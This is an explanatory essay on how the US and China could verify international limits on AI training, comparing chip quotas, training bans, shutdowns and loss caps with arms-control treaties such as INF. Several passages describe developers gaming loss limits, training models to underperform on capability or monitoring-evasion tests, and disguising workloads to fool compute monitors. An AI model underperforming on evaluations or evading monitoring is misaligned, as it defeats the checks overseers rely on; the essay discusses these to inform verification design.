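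Plan A combines control of the chip supply with monitored data centres. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short summary, describes a joint US–Chinese regime that would track 98.5 per cent of chips through audited sites called "whitesites". AI companies would continue to develop more capable models under supervision, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of a human genius. According to the summary, the verification technology would take one to two years to develop, and the plan assumes that untrackable computing will not be feasible for about ten years.

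Even tracking 98.5 per cent of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch AI has counted would leave about 300,000 untracked. If all of these were as fast as H100s and worked together, they could reach 10^27 FLOP in a little over three months. They would probably be scattered among many owners, which would make such a run much harder, but the world's chip stock would also be larger by 2029. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain about them.

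Plan A's most unusual rule would make all AI research public. This would remove much of the usual objection to inspectors, because an inspector who sees a training job learns little if the method has already been published. Publication would also help anyone running a hidden project. MIRI's draft treaty instead restricts research.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan is only half a deal, because it describes in detail how to make computing visible to governments but includes no procedures for making decisions. Inspectors could report that a country had used too much compute for research, but the two governments would still have to decide whether to believe them and how to respond. The plan does rely on a threat, which it calls "mutually assured compute destruction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

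### Limits on what a model can do

OpenAI has proposed limiting capability more directly. *People must remain in control of the future*, which its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on 30 November 2026, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits would change over time, and developers would have to put safeguards in place before each step up.

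A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), had proposed limits based on pretraining loss, or perplexity, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Log-perplexity, also called loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, a model that always gives the right token a probability of 37 per cent has a loss of 0.99, and one that always gives it 50 per cent has a loss of 0.69.

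Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7. He proposes that developers agree not to go below a given score until they can understand and monitor their models better, for example with a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning. He does not say what the first limit should be.

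Loss has advantages for verification. It is measured for each model, so an auditor does not need a national total. A developer can also track it during training and stop before reaching the limit. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training.

Comparing scores between companies is harder. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the average loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 80. A model that divides the passage into 100 tokens scores 0.80, while one that uses 120 scores 0.67 and appears to have passed Pachocki's danger zone. An auditor could fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead, but would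 also need a common test text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that differences in training data also affect the scores.

Kaplan's reply for Anthropic in December raised the more serious problem that the measure is easy to game. A developer could change how it trains a model so that the loss looks worse, at almost no cost and without making the model weaker, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article. The limit would give companies a reason to do this, whereas they usually want their models to score well on tests.

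Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. A model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero has infinite perplexity on any text containing one, but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that, but a subtler trick would be to make the model less confident about every token without changing its first choice. An auditor who knew about this trick could correct the probabilities before scoring them, but would have to anticipate each new one.

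Kaplan also used OpenAI's published losses to show how much the measure leaves out. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures, along with capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many tests.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
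| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. o3's advantage came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Kaplan fears that a limit on loss would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks could make models more likely to behave in ways their developers did not intend.

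A limit on loss might still slow progress. Ivanov compared 19 openly available models released between January 2025 and July 2026, using a measure of loss that did not depend on how each model divided text. At the same loss, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. If the leading companies' models followed the same pattern, a cap on loss could at most halve the pace. Ivanov is unsure whether they would, especially once a cap gave companies a reason to put all their effort into the later stages of training.

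Kaplan would combine loss with a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies, where they could test models the public cannot use. A developer could train a model to do badly on some of these tests too, but faking all of them consistently would be harder. The auditors would also need to know that they had seen every model, which again requires an account of the company's chips and how they were used.

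## Does the case for bans survive chips that serve both permitted and banned work?

After May 1991, any Soviet SS-20 was illegal, regardless of its location or intended use. An AI chip does not break a training ban by existing, or even by running at full speed. If an inspector finds 10,000 chips in a registered data centre, the equipment is lawful, so the inspector has to learn what the chips are computing before accusing anyone of a violation.

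Most of the advantages of a total ban came from the banned object having no lawful use, so they don't carry over to a ban on AI training, where the same chips can do permitted work. A secret training project can use the same suppliers, repair firms and staff as lawful data centres. A mechanic who saw one INF missile knew that it was illegal, but a technician replacing a faulty chip may not know whether the rack is training a model or serving customers. An accused government can always reply that the chips are serving customers. Lawful chips provide the same cover for cheating under a quota.

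Suppose a country has 100 data centres and is using one of them for an illegal run. Perfect satellite photographs of all 100 would give an analyst no reason to suspect one more than another. In an earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) doubt that satellites could even tell AI data centres from other kinds.

Part of the case for bans survives, because a single run above the threshold without a permit proves a violation, however many lawful runs there have been. If inspectors could recognise such a run as easily as they could recognise a missile, a training ban would be about as easy to verify as the INF Treaty.

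### Counting chips or watching them

A quota on chips limits physical objects, so an inspector who finds an unregistered chip has found a violation, just as with an unlabelled missile. Inspectors need to enter the building and read serial numbers, but they do not need to see any code. Scher and Thiergart estimated that within a year governments could set up a chip register and have inspectors count the chips in data centres.

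They were much less confident about showing that known chips are not doing a large training run, which they called difficult. Once inspectors have counted the chips, the count remains valid as long as cameras show that nobody has moved them. But a chip's work can change in seconds, so a visit on Monday gives inspectors little evidence of what it did on Tuesday.

The ceiling is therefore easier to verify than the ban, which partly reverses the usual ranking. But the two rules do not achieve the same thing, because a country within its quota may train whatever it likes. A training ban also needs most of the verification measures that a quota needs. Lifland argues that nearly every rule short of switching off the chips, including a rule that companies get approval before a training run, requires checking both how many chips there are and what they are being used for.

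### Where does training stop?

When a model answers a question, which is called inference, computation runs from input to output. Training adds a second stage that works backwards through the model to calculate a gradient, a number for each parameter that shows which way to adjust it. The chips then share their gradients and update the parameters. Ordinary pre-training repeats these steps many times, so an inspector with good access could probably distinguish it from inference.

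Reinforcement learning mixes training with inference. Before each update, the model attempts many tasks, and producing these attempts, called rollouts, is inference. Dean and Larsen count rollouts as part of a company's internal inference, along with its coding agents and its tests of finished models, and then have reviewers decide which of this work helps improve capabilities. Work for customers can also contribute to training. In their example of a company that has not slowed down, 2 per cent of all compute goes to answering customers whose conversations the company later trains on.

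Ord (2025) similarly argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the industry's growing use of inference will affect governance differently depending on whether developers use it mainly to serve customers better or as part of training inside the company. The chips may do the same calculations in either case.

A treaty could avoid the problem by defining which computation counts as training, but the definition would determine which runs are legal. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^23 FLOP to generate rollouts and 2 × 10^23 to update the model. Under a limit of 10^24, the run is legal if only the updates count and illegal if the rollouts count as well. To apply the stricter rule, inspectors would have to trace text from the chips that generated it to the chips used to train on it. This would be difficult because text from ordinary inference can be used for training months later, perhaps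 at another site.

Several small runs can also add up to a large one. If a developer does five runs of 3 × 10^23 FLOP, each continuing from the model the previous one produced, the final model has had 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training. The MIRI draft's limit on further training would cover this, but inspectors can apply it only if they know which model each run started from.

Monitoring what models write would not fully solve this. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers software that reads all inference traffic for signs of forbidden research. It concludes that this would give high confidence only if the software covered nearly all the relevant clusters, because inference needs relatively few chips.

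### Switching the chips off

A different rule could once again give inspectors a violation they can recognise. The simplest would require all AI chips to stay off, so that nobody has to distinguish training from inference. At a known site, inspectors could check this with seals, cameras and an electricity meter. A meter reading near zero is far easier to interpret than one of eight megawatts.

Shutdown is also the option closest to being ready, since an operator can cut power to a whole facility from one point, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out. David (in Somerville) (2026), a LessWrong contributor who disclaims expertise, concludes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. Better verification tools would then let them reopen.

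A shutdown would bring back much of what made the INF ban work. There would be no lawful industry to service a secret cluster, and any employee who saw AI chips running would know they were illegal. If a tip led inspectors to a suspicious building, they could find out whether it violated the ban by walking in, without asking for records.

They would still need the tip, because small clusters would remain as hard to find as under a training ban. Scher and Thiergart suggest using the definition of an AI chip in American export controls, which leaves out most other processors.

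The chips would also still exist after a shutdown. The INF Treaty required the missiles to be destroyed, so a government that left it would have had to build new ones, whereas a government that left a shutdown agreement would only have to restore the power. Scher and colleagues distinguish between ensuring that nobody has the chips and ensuring that nobody misuses them. A shutdown without destruction is closer to the second, though inspectors can check it almost as easily as the first.

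### Banning new chips

Governments could instead ban the manufacture of AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible now because so few companies can make them, which is also why tracking new chips is feasible. They judge that nobody could build a secret factory for leading AI chips today. If smaller or simpler chips became enough for dangerous training, a secret factory might become possible, but it would still be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

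Finding a type of chip that did not exist when the ban began would be enough to show a violation. A newly made copy of an older chip would be harder to tell apart from old stock, so the agreement would still need a register of the chips that existed at the start.

A milder rule would allow chip production but ban making or transferring unregistered chips. Manual registration could begin soon, but better labels would take longer. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated two to four years for chips that report their location by answering timed signals, and one to five years for hardware that shows whether anyone has tampered with it.

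Neither rule covers how people use the millions of leading chips that already exist. A production ban is a true ban and probably easy to verify, but for years it would therefore limit the growth of training more than training itself.

### Data centres that can only answer questions

Another approach is to let the chips run but make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart describe dividing a data centre into pods of perhaps 128 chips. The chips inside a pod exchange data at full speed, while the connection out of the pod is fast enough for text but too slow for gradients.

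Some illustrative figures show why this might work. Suppose several pods try to train a model with 100 billion parameters together by exchanging one gradient per parameter at every step. At two bytes per gradient, each pod has to send 200 gigabytes per step. A pod writing 100,000 tokens of text a second, at about five bytes per token, needs to send only half a megabyte a second. Even over a connection ten times that fast, sending one set of gradients would take 11 hours, and a run of 10,000 steps would take almost 13 years.

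Inspectors would then be looking for an object again, a cable or switch that should not be there. They could find it with cameras and physical inspections, without needing new chips or access to code. Scher and Thiergart thought this might be among the most effective methods if governments needed verification soon, because it requires only small changes to existing equipment. The MIRI draft treaty includes such limits, along with limits on how fast the chips may run.

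Methods for dispersed training that cut the necessary bandwidth to about a hundredth would shorten those 13 years to about six weeks, plus the time for the computation itself. A pod can also train a model without any outside connection. At the speeds used earlier, 128 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in seven and a half months but would need about 62 years to reach 10^26. Pods therefore work much better with a high threshold than with the one MIRI proposes. They would also hamper lawful services that handle images or video, and they would not stop someone from using the text that leaves a pod as training data elsewhere.

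Cryptography may help show that a site runs only permitted models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that lets a company commit to a particular model and then prove mathematically that a given response came from it. Inspectors could use such proofs to confirm the company's account of its inference. But a proof about one response does not show what the site's other chips are doing, so inspectors would also have to account for the rest of the site's computing time.

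Researchers disagree about how much to rely on inference-only sites. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends verifying these sites first and adding verified training later. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against devoting most of the field's technical and political effort to them. Lui writes that checking that training stays within agreed limits is arguably harder but would allow some training to continue.

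### Checking the work itself

Workload verification would leave chips fully usable and check what each one is doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by researchers at the American research organisation RAND, divides the task much as Lifland does, into checking declared work and ruling out undeclared work.

The paper proposes six largely independent layers of checks. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the data cables between them, and sensors that measure physical signs such as power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, but they expect that cheats could get round the technical layers until substantial further research is done. The layers that rely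 on people could start soonest, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

The sensors would help inspectors account for a site's computing. Inspectors would estimate the total, subtract the work they have confirmed, and check whether the remainder is large enough for a violation. Suppose a site with 10,000 H100s runs for 100 days and inspectors can confirm 95 per cent of its work. The other 5 per cent comes to about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which would be enough to break MIRI's limit but is less than 2 per cent of a 10^26 FLOP training run.

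Baker and colleagues' system is designed to detect only work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s would do about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in two months, so a run just over MIRI's limit is smaller than the work the system is designed to detect.

In July 2025 Harack, Trager and colleagues, a group led from Oxford, similarly judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* that governments could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could do so after about five years of serious effort. One version of their plan requires special monitoring hardware in the data centres, plus a separate data centre that both sides have checked and trust to run confidential tests. They deliberately assumed difficult conditions, including rapid progress in algorithms and efficient training across many small sites.

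Experiments since then are encouraging but small. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while the chip was idle or running a small language model. Software learned the pattern of this declared work and flagged anything else. On the test day, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

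This method makes training recognisable by changing the rule, so that the monitor checks a chip for any work its owner has not declared rather than for training specifically. Undeclared work is then the equivalent of an unlabelled missile. The method has the corresponding weakness that it depends entirely on the first recording. When Kimpson left idle time out of that recording, the monitor raised alarms almost continuously while the chip was idle, so an inspector would have noticed the mistake. But if an owner trained during the recording, the monitor could later miss hidden training without any sign of failure.

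An alarm is also weaker evidence of a violation than a banned missile is. Kimpson's monitor raised an alarm during 99.8 per cent of the time that the chip spent on undeclared work unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which starts an investigation and may have an innocent explanation. The monitor would not reveal whether declared inference was producing data for reinforcement learning, because the inference would match its declaration.

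False alarms could become a burden at scale. If each of 10,000 chips had a probe that gave one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face about 1,100 an hour. They could ignore isolated alarms, since a large run involves many chips at once, but Kimpson did not test groups of chips. The true rate is also uncertain, because the tested chip was in use for only half an hour of those 8.8 hours.

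Kimpson reports two other 2026 experiments in which software learned from labelled examples to distinguish training from inference. One identified training with 97 per cent accuracy on unfamiliar families of models, and the other reached 98 per cent across nine types of chip. Detection fell to as low as 43 per cent when the operator used certain disguises the software had not seen before. Kimpson did not test those disguises, or an opponent who kept adapting to the monitor, as a government might.

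Chips could report their own activity, but *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that current chips provide little data an outsider can trust, and that a well-resourced owner can modify them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes recording the traffic between a cluster and the outside world, but does not address how to decide whether the declared work obeys the rules.

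*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes how such records might be used. Devices on the cables would give inspectors a short code for each piece of traffic, while the owner kept the traffic itself. Inspectors could later pick pieces at random, and the owner would have to produce them in a sealed facility. Computers there would re-run the work and compare the results.

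Random checks suit training bans because a large run takes a long time, which gives inspectors many chances to catch it. Suppose they re-run one job in a thousand, and an illegal run appears in the records as 10,000 falsely described jobs. The chance that they pick at least one of those jobs is above 99.99 per cent. If the run appears as only 500 jobs, the chance is 39 per cent. But a re-run may fail to match the records because of a hardware fault or a software error rather than cheating, so the two governments would have to agree beforehand how to investigate a mismatch.

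By the second half of 2026, companies were testing some of these parts together. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026), by the engineering firm Amodo, describes two projects. Amodo is building a system to re-run work on one rack of H200s. The start-up Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100s. A government-funded team is trying to defeat that equipment and will publish both its failures and its successes. A treaty would need the same equipment to work at sites with hundreds of thousands of chips, against a government that did not want it to.

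### Five rules compared

The table lists the rules roughly from easiest to hardest to verify. All of them also require a search for hidden chips or factories.

| Rule | What to count | What to classify | What one sighting proves | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown of all AI chips | Declared chips, at the start | Whether a processor is an AI chip, and whether it is on | A running AI chip is a violation | Power supplies and seals at data centres |
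| Ban on making AI chips | Existing chips, at the start | Whether a chip is an AI chip, and whether it is new | A new AI chip is a violation | Chip, memory and packaging plants |
| Chip quota | Every chip, its speed and its owner, continuously | Type of chip | An unregistered chip is a violation; a registered one proves nothing | Registers and serial numbers, but no code |
| Training ban | FLOP in each run and in the runs before it | Training or inference, and which jobs belong together | A data centre proves nothing; an unpermitted run above the threshold is a violation | Constant monitoring, and usually records of the work |
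| Cap on the share of compute for research | FLOP for research, and FLOP in total | The purpose of every job | One research job proves nothing | Detailed logs from every site |

This ranking is a judgement based on the evidence above, since nobody has tried the five rules side by side. The INF argument applies well to the two rules that ban something an inspector can recognise, either a running chip or a new chip. It applies poorly to a training ban, but a training ban still has an advantage over a share cap because inspectors can prove a violation from one run without knowing the company's total.

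Specialists would dispute several of these rankings. There is a good case for putting the production ban first, because a chip factory is much harder to hide than a room full of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. If it does, the differences may matter less than they seem, because a government with a large hidden stock could defeat any rule that limits what chips do.

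Lifland's argument implies that a training ban and a share cap are about equally hard to verify, since both require inspectors to account for all the chips and what they are used for. The argument is probably right if inspectors have to identify every job. It is less convincing if they can rely on slow connections between pods, which restrict large training runs without revealing what any job is for.

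How much harder a training ban is to verify than a chip quota depends most on future research. If Harack and colleagues are right about what five years of work could achieve, inspectors may eventually be able to check how chips are used almost as confidently as they can count them. Scher and Thiergart are more doubtful that any method of classifying work would succeed against a state determined to evade it.

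## What does a ban cost in exchange for easier verification?

Shutting down every AI chip would be the easiest AI rule to verify, but it would also give up the most. The INF Treaty involved a milder version of the same trade. In their 2018 column for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Blair and Schwartz agreed that its total ban had made verification easier, but they still advised future negotiators to choose limits, because a permanent ban left the United States and Russia little room to adapt when the world changed.

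When the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty in 1987, they were the only great powers. By 2018 NATO had expanded eastwards, and Russia's short-range missiles could not easily reach important NATO targets from the Russian mainland. Russia could have based them in its enclave of Kaliningrad, but NATO countries surround it. China had never joined the treaty, which would have banned about 95 per cent of its missiles. Blair and Schwartz thought the treaty might have had a better chance of surviving if it had let each country build a limited number of missiles to respond to these changes. They added that better satellites and sensors had made breaches of a ceiling easier to detect.

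They would also have confined the treaty to nuclear-armed missiles, so that Russia could have met some of its needs with conventional ones. That would have made verification harder, because many missiles can carry either kind of warhead. The INF Treaty banned both nuclear-armed and conventional missiles, so inspectors did not have to find out which warhead a missile carried.

### Would a limit have saved the treaty?

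A ceiling might have kept Russia in the INF Treaty. If Russia wanted a few dozen missiles aimed at particular NATO sites, it could have declared the 9M729, and the argument about the missile's range would have mattered much less.

The American complaint about China would have been harder to satisfy. A ceiling high enough for the United States to match China's missiles would have let Russia deploy the same number against Europe, which the treaty was meant to prevent. Negotiators could have set a separate ceiling for each region. But the regional limits they nearly agreed on in 1987 would have helped neither country in 2018, because they kept both sides' missiles out of Europe and the American ones far from China.

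Other treaties do not show that ceilings last longer than bans.

| Treaty | Rule | Planned duration | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Ceiling | Unlimited | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| INF Treaty | Ban | Unlimited | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
| START | Ceiling | 15 years | Expired in 2009; New START took effect in 2011 |
| New START | Ceiling | 10 years, extended by 5 | Russia suspended it in 2023; expired in 2026 with no successor |
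| Chemical Weapons Convention | Ban | Unlimited | Still in force |

A ceiling can also become too tight. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because it wanted more defences than the ceiling allowed. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty, which capped tanks and other heavy weapons, among the agreements that governments have abandoned. Expiry dates have a mixed record too, since START had a successor and New START did not. Five treaties are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that relations between governments matter more than whether the rule is a ban or a ceiling.

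Blair and Schwartz preferred a "Changing Circumstances Clause" to an expiry date. Either country could invoke it to start a renegotiation period, and the treaty would lapse if they failed to agree. But the INF Treaty already let either side leave on six months' notice. The clause would have required the two sides to negotiate first, but a government that wanted to leave could have waited for the talks to fail.

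### What inspectors learn by accident

Under both bans and ceilings, inspectors have to see enough to reassure their own government, but what they see may also help it attack the other country or outbuild it. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) call this the transparency–security trade-off in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. If one side needs more access to be reassured than the other can safely allow, no agreement is possible. Coe and Vaynman show that without this problem two governments could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could keep adding inspections until cheating was too likely to be caught.

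Coe and Vaynman use the trade-off to explain why Iraq obstructed inspectors when it had no banned weapons left to hide. The inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security service that had concealed his weapons programmes. That service also protected him personally, at a time when the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. The CIA had also infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Many accounts say that Saddam wanted Iran to think he was armed, but Coe and Vaynman cite research by Gregory Koblentz that found no evidence for this.

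A state can be as reluctant to reveal military weakness as military strength. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because they would have revealed what the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

### When does a ban need less access?

A ban needs less access when it leaves nothing lawful to inspect. This is partly why the two sides could drop searches of undeclared sites under the INF Treaty. Coe and Vaynman also credit better inspection methods, such as the sensor at Votkinsk, which did not reveal the technical details of lawful missiles. START used factory monitoring too, so this improvement did not depend on a ban.

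As Schelling's objection to zero suggests, a ban can also need closer monitoring than a ceiling. Coe and Vaynman's model shows when. Leaving out the discount they apply to future payoffs, a country has no reason to cheat secretly if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons project succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors detect the project if it does not succeed. S is the value created by the deal, which the cheat could lose. G is the gain from having the new weapons rather than being caught and punished, and k is the cost of the attempt.

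Suppose λ is 0.1, S is 10 and k is 1. If a first nuclear weapon would transform the balance of power, G might be 60, and monitors would need a 44 per cent chance of detecting the project in each period. If the country already had 100 lawful weapons, G for a few more might be only 25, and a 6 per cent chance would be enough. These numbers are invented, but Coe and Vaynman also conclude that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero.

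How easily a ban can be verified also depends on what it covers. Inspectors could verify a ban on producing bomb material by visiting a fairly small number of large plants. If only turning the material into weapons were illegal, they might have to visit many military bases, where the work could look like tests of ordinary explosives.

Governments can sometimes reduce the need for access by banning more. Coe and Vaynman point out that the powers of the 1920s and 1930s could have outlawed all mechanised vehicles, civilian and military. Spies could then have recognised a violation without working out what a lorry was for, but every country would have lost its lorries. A shutdown of AI chips would likewise make violations easier to recognise, but civilians would lose the use of the chips. Coe and Vaynman's model does not include this loss to civilians, and they say such deals need more research.

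### The same trade-off in a data centre

Daley applies their argument to a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China declare every large training run in advance, and any undeclared run is illegal. To check compliance, inspectors might ask for chip inventories, network layouts and usage records. These could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, which sites do national-security work, and how a leading company organises its training.

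Better AI tools would help analysts detect cheating, but would also help them extract secrets from the same records, perhaps years later. A government that feared this would hold data back. The other side would then be less certain and would ask for more data. Daley concludes that better monitoring technology could therefore leave fewer deals that both sides would accept.

Daley proposes "filterability" as a remedy, meaning that the monitoring system separates compliance information from everything else and lets the inspected country check what leaves the site. The Votkinsk sensor did something similar for missiles. Daley admits that it is conjecture whether anyone could do this for large-scale computing against a hostile state. One method for limiting information leaks has been tested on only six narrow tasks.

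Nobody has yet negotiated this kind of access, so Daley's feedback loop remains a prediction. It would also affect some AI rules more than others, because the rules that are hardest to verify would tend to expose the most information. Inspectors would learn little from a sealed data centre without power, but a great deal from the job logs needed to verify a cap on research compute.

### Who gives up more?

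A ban sets the same rule for everyone, but whoever is ahead gives up the most. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would give up its lead in AI under their training ban.

Quotas can account for such differences, but governments then have to agree on each country's share. Suppose the United States has 80 units of computing power and China has 20. With equal quotas of 50, the Americans would have to scrap 30 units while the Chinese could add 30. Quotas of 80 and 20 would preserve the American advantage for as long as the treaty lasted. A training ban avoids this argument, though not completely, because the United States would still have four times as much computing power for running existing models, or for training a new one if the ban collapsed.

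The naval treaty of 1922 shows how unequal quotas can fail. It allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States or Britain. Japan accepted this ratio but came to resent it, demanded equality and left the naval treaty system in 1936. A country that expects to grow will probably not accept a smaller share permanently. Regular reviews could adjust the shares, but they would give each side a reason to build as much as possible before the next review. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* cites Schelling's account of the general difficulty, a tension between the gains two sides share from cooperating and each side's wish for the best terms.

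Daley thinks both countries could value early warning of each other's large training runs if neither expected a small lead to last. If a lead could become permanent and decisive, the country in front would have little reason to accept monitoring. A ban would be even harder for it to accept, because it would also have to stop its large training runs.

Plan A, the proposal for supervised AI development, assumes that China would want a deal because it would be falling behind. A critic of the plan doubted this because the American lead in models was perhaps eight months and China led in batteries, industrial robots and electricity generation. The AI Futures Project replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. That is a fair answer, but it means that whichever country is ahead has a reason to hold out, so agreement may be easiest while neither is sure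 who will win.

### Stop or slow down?

The case for a strict training ban depends on how dangerous its supporters think superintelligence is. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent. Scher and colleagues want training to stop before it produces a dangerous model, because once one exists, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new ones.

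They acknowledge that a ban would have drawbacks besides giving up the American lead: the world would forgo useful AI capabilities, industry and financial markets would lose money, inspections might leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers. On the risk of abuse, they argue that the present course is worse because it could leave superintelligence under the control of one to ten people.

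Supporters of limited development want to keep more of AI's benefits and use better models to help make AI safe. According to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. A deal that allowed some progress might also be easier to sustain. In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, such a deal could be worth more to governments, so a government that cheated would have more to lose. However, a government that feared extinction would already value a ban very highly.

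Scher and colleagues reply that the first systems able to help with safety research might themselves be unsafe, and that weaker ones might not help enough. The strongest counterargument is that a ban could need to last decades and might not. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might have to weigh the risk of someone else's secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Blair and Schwartz raised much the same objection to the INF Treaty.

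Limited development has its own drawback, a loss of privacy. Under Plan A, governments could monitor most of the text that people exchange with AI models, and the critic objected that almost all of society would depend on those models by then. The AI Futures Project answered that surveillance would be worse without the plan, and that the plan would still work if much more of people's AI use were private.

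A ban can be flexible. In 2019, after an attempted assassination in England, the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added the Novichok nerve agents to its strictest list. Scher and colleagues would make the training thresholds adjustable and lift the restrictions when certain conditions were met rather than on a fixed date. Possible conditions include years of success in solving safety problems, established agreement that the methods work, and a globally monitored project to build the next systems. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests a more limited pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

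A ban with review dates would need a rule for what happens if a review ends without agreement. If the ban lapsed, either country could end it by refusing to compromise, and both would have a reason to stockpile chips beforehand. If it continued, a country that wanted changes could get them only by threatening to withdraw. Continuing by default is safer if the danger is as great as Scher and colleagues believe, but someone who thinks the danger is small would see it as repeating the INF Treaty's mistake.

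### What Washington and Beijing had agreed

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI risks but had not announced any limit on training or chips. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping discussed safeguards in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). When they met at the White House in September, Xi called for AI safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

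That summit did produce a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describe the dialogue as a way "to exchange views on risks and benefits", which commits neither country to any restrictions.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither government had explained how this would work. The agreement is a ban in form, but it would be very hard to verify, because a missile launch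 looks the same from outside whether a person or a computer ordered it.

Any ban on building superintelligence would need to define it. Trump said the US and Chinese leaders had discussed superintelligence without going into a specific definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

The US and China continued to compete over chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said China had ordered few of the H200s it was allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own supply.

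Some American analysts doubt that talks can lead to limits. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire predicts that Beijing will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith and recommends a narrow dialogue backed by strict export controls. The National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank, argues that counting and capping suits weapons but not a general-purpose technology. This objection is strong against rules based on what AI is used for, but weaker against limits on chips, which inspectors can count.

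Researchers from the two countries have gone further than their governments. On 24 November, twelve Chinese and Western authors published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), on how the two countries might check each other's commitments. They discuss turning broad safety goals into specific claims that inspectors could check through oversight, technical proofs or monitoring of infrastructure. They write that these methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries would accept will require more research and testing. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
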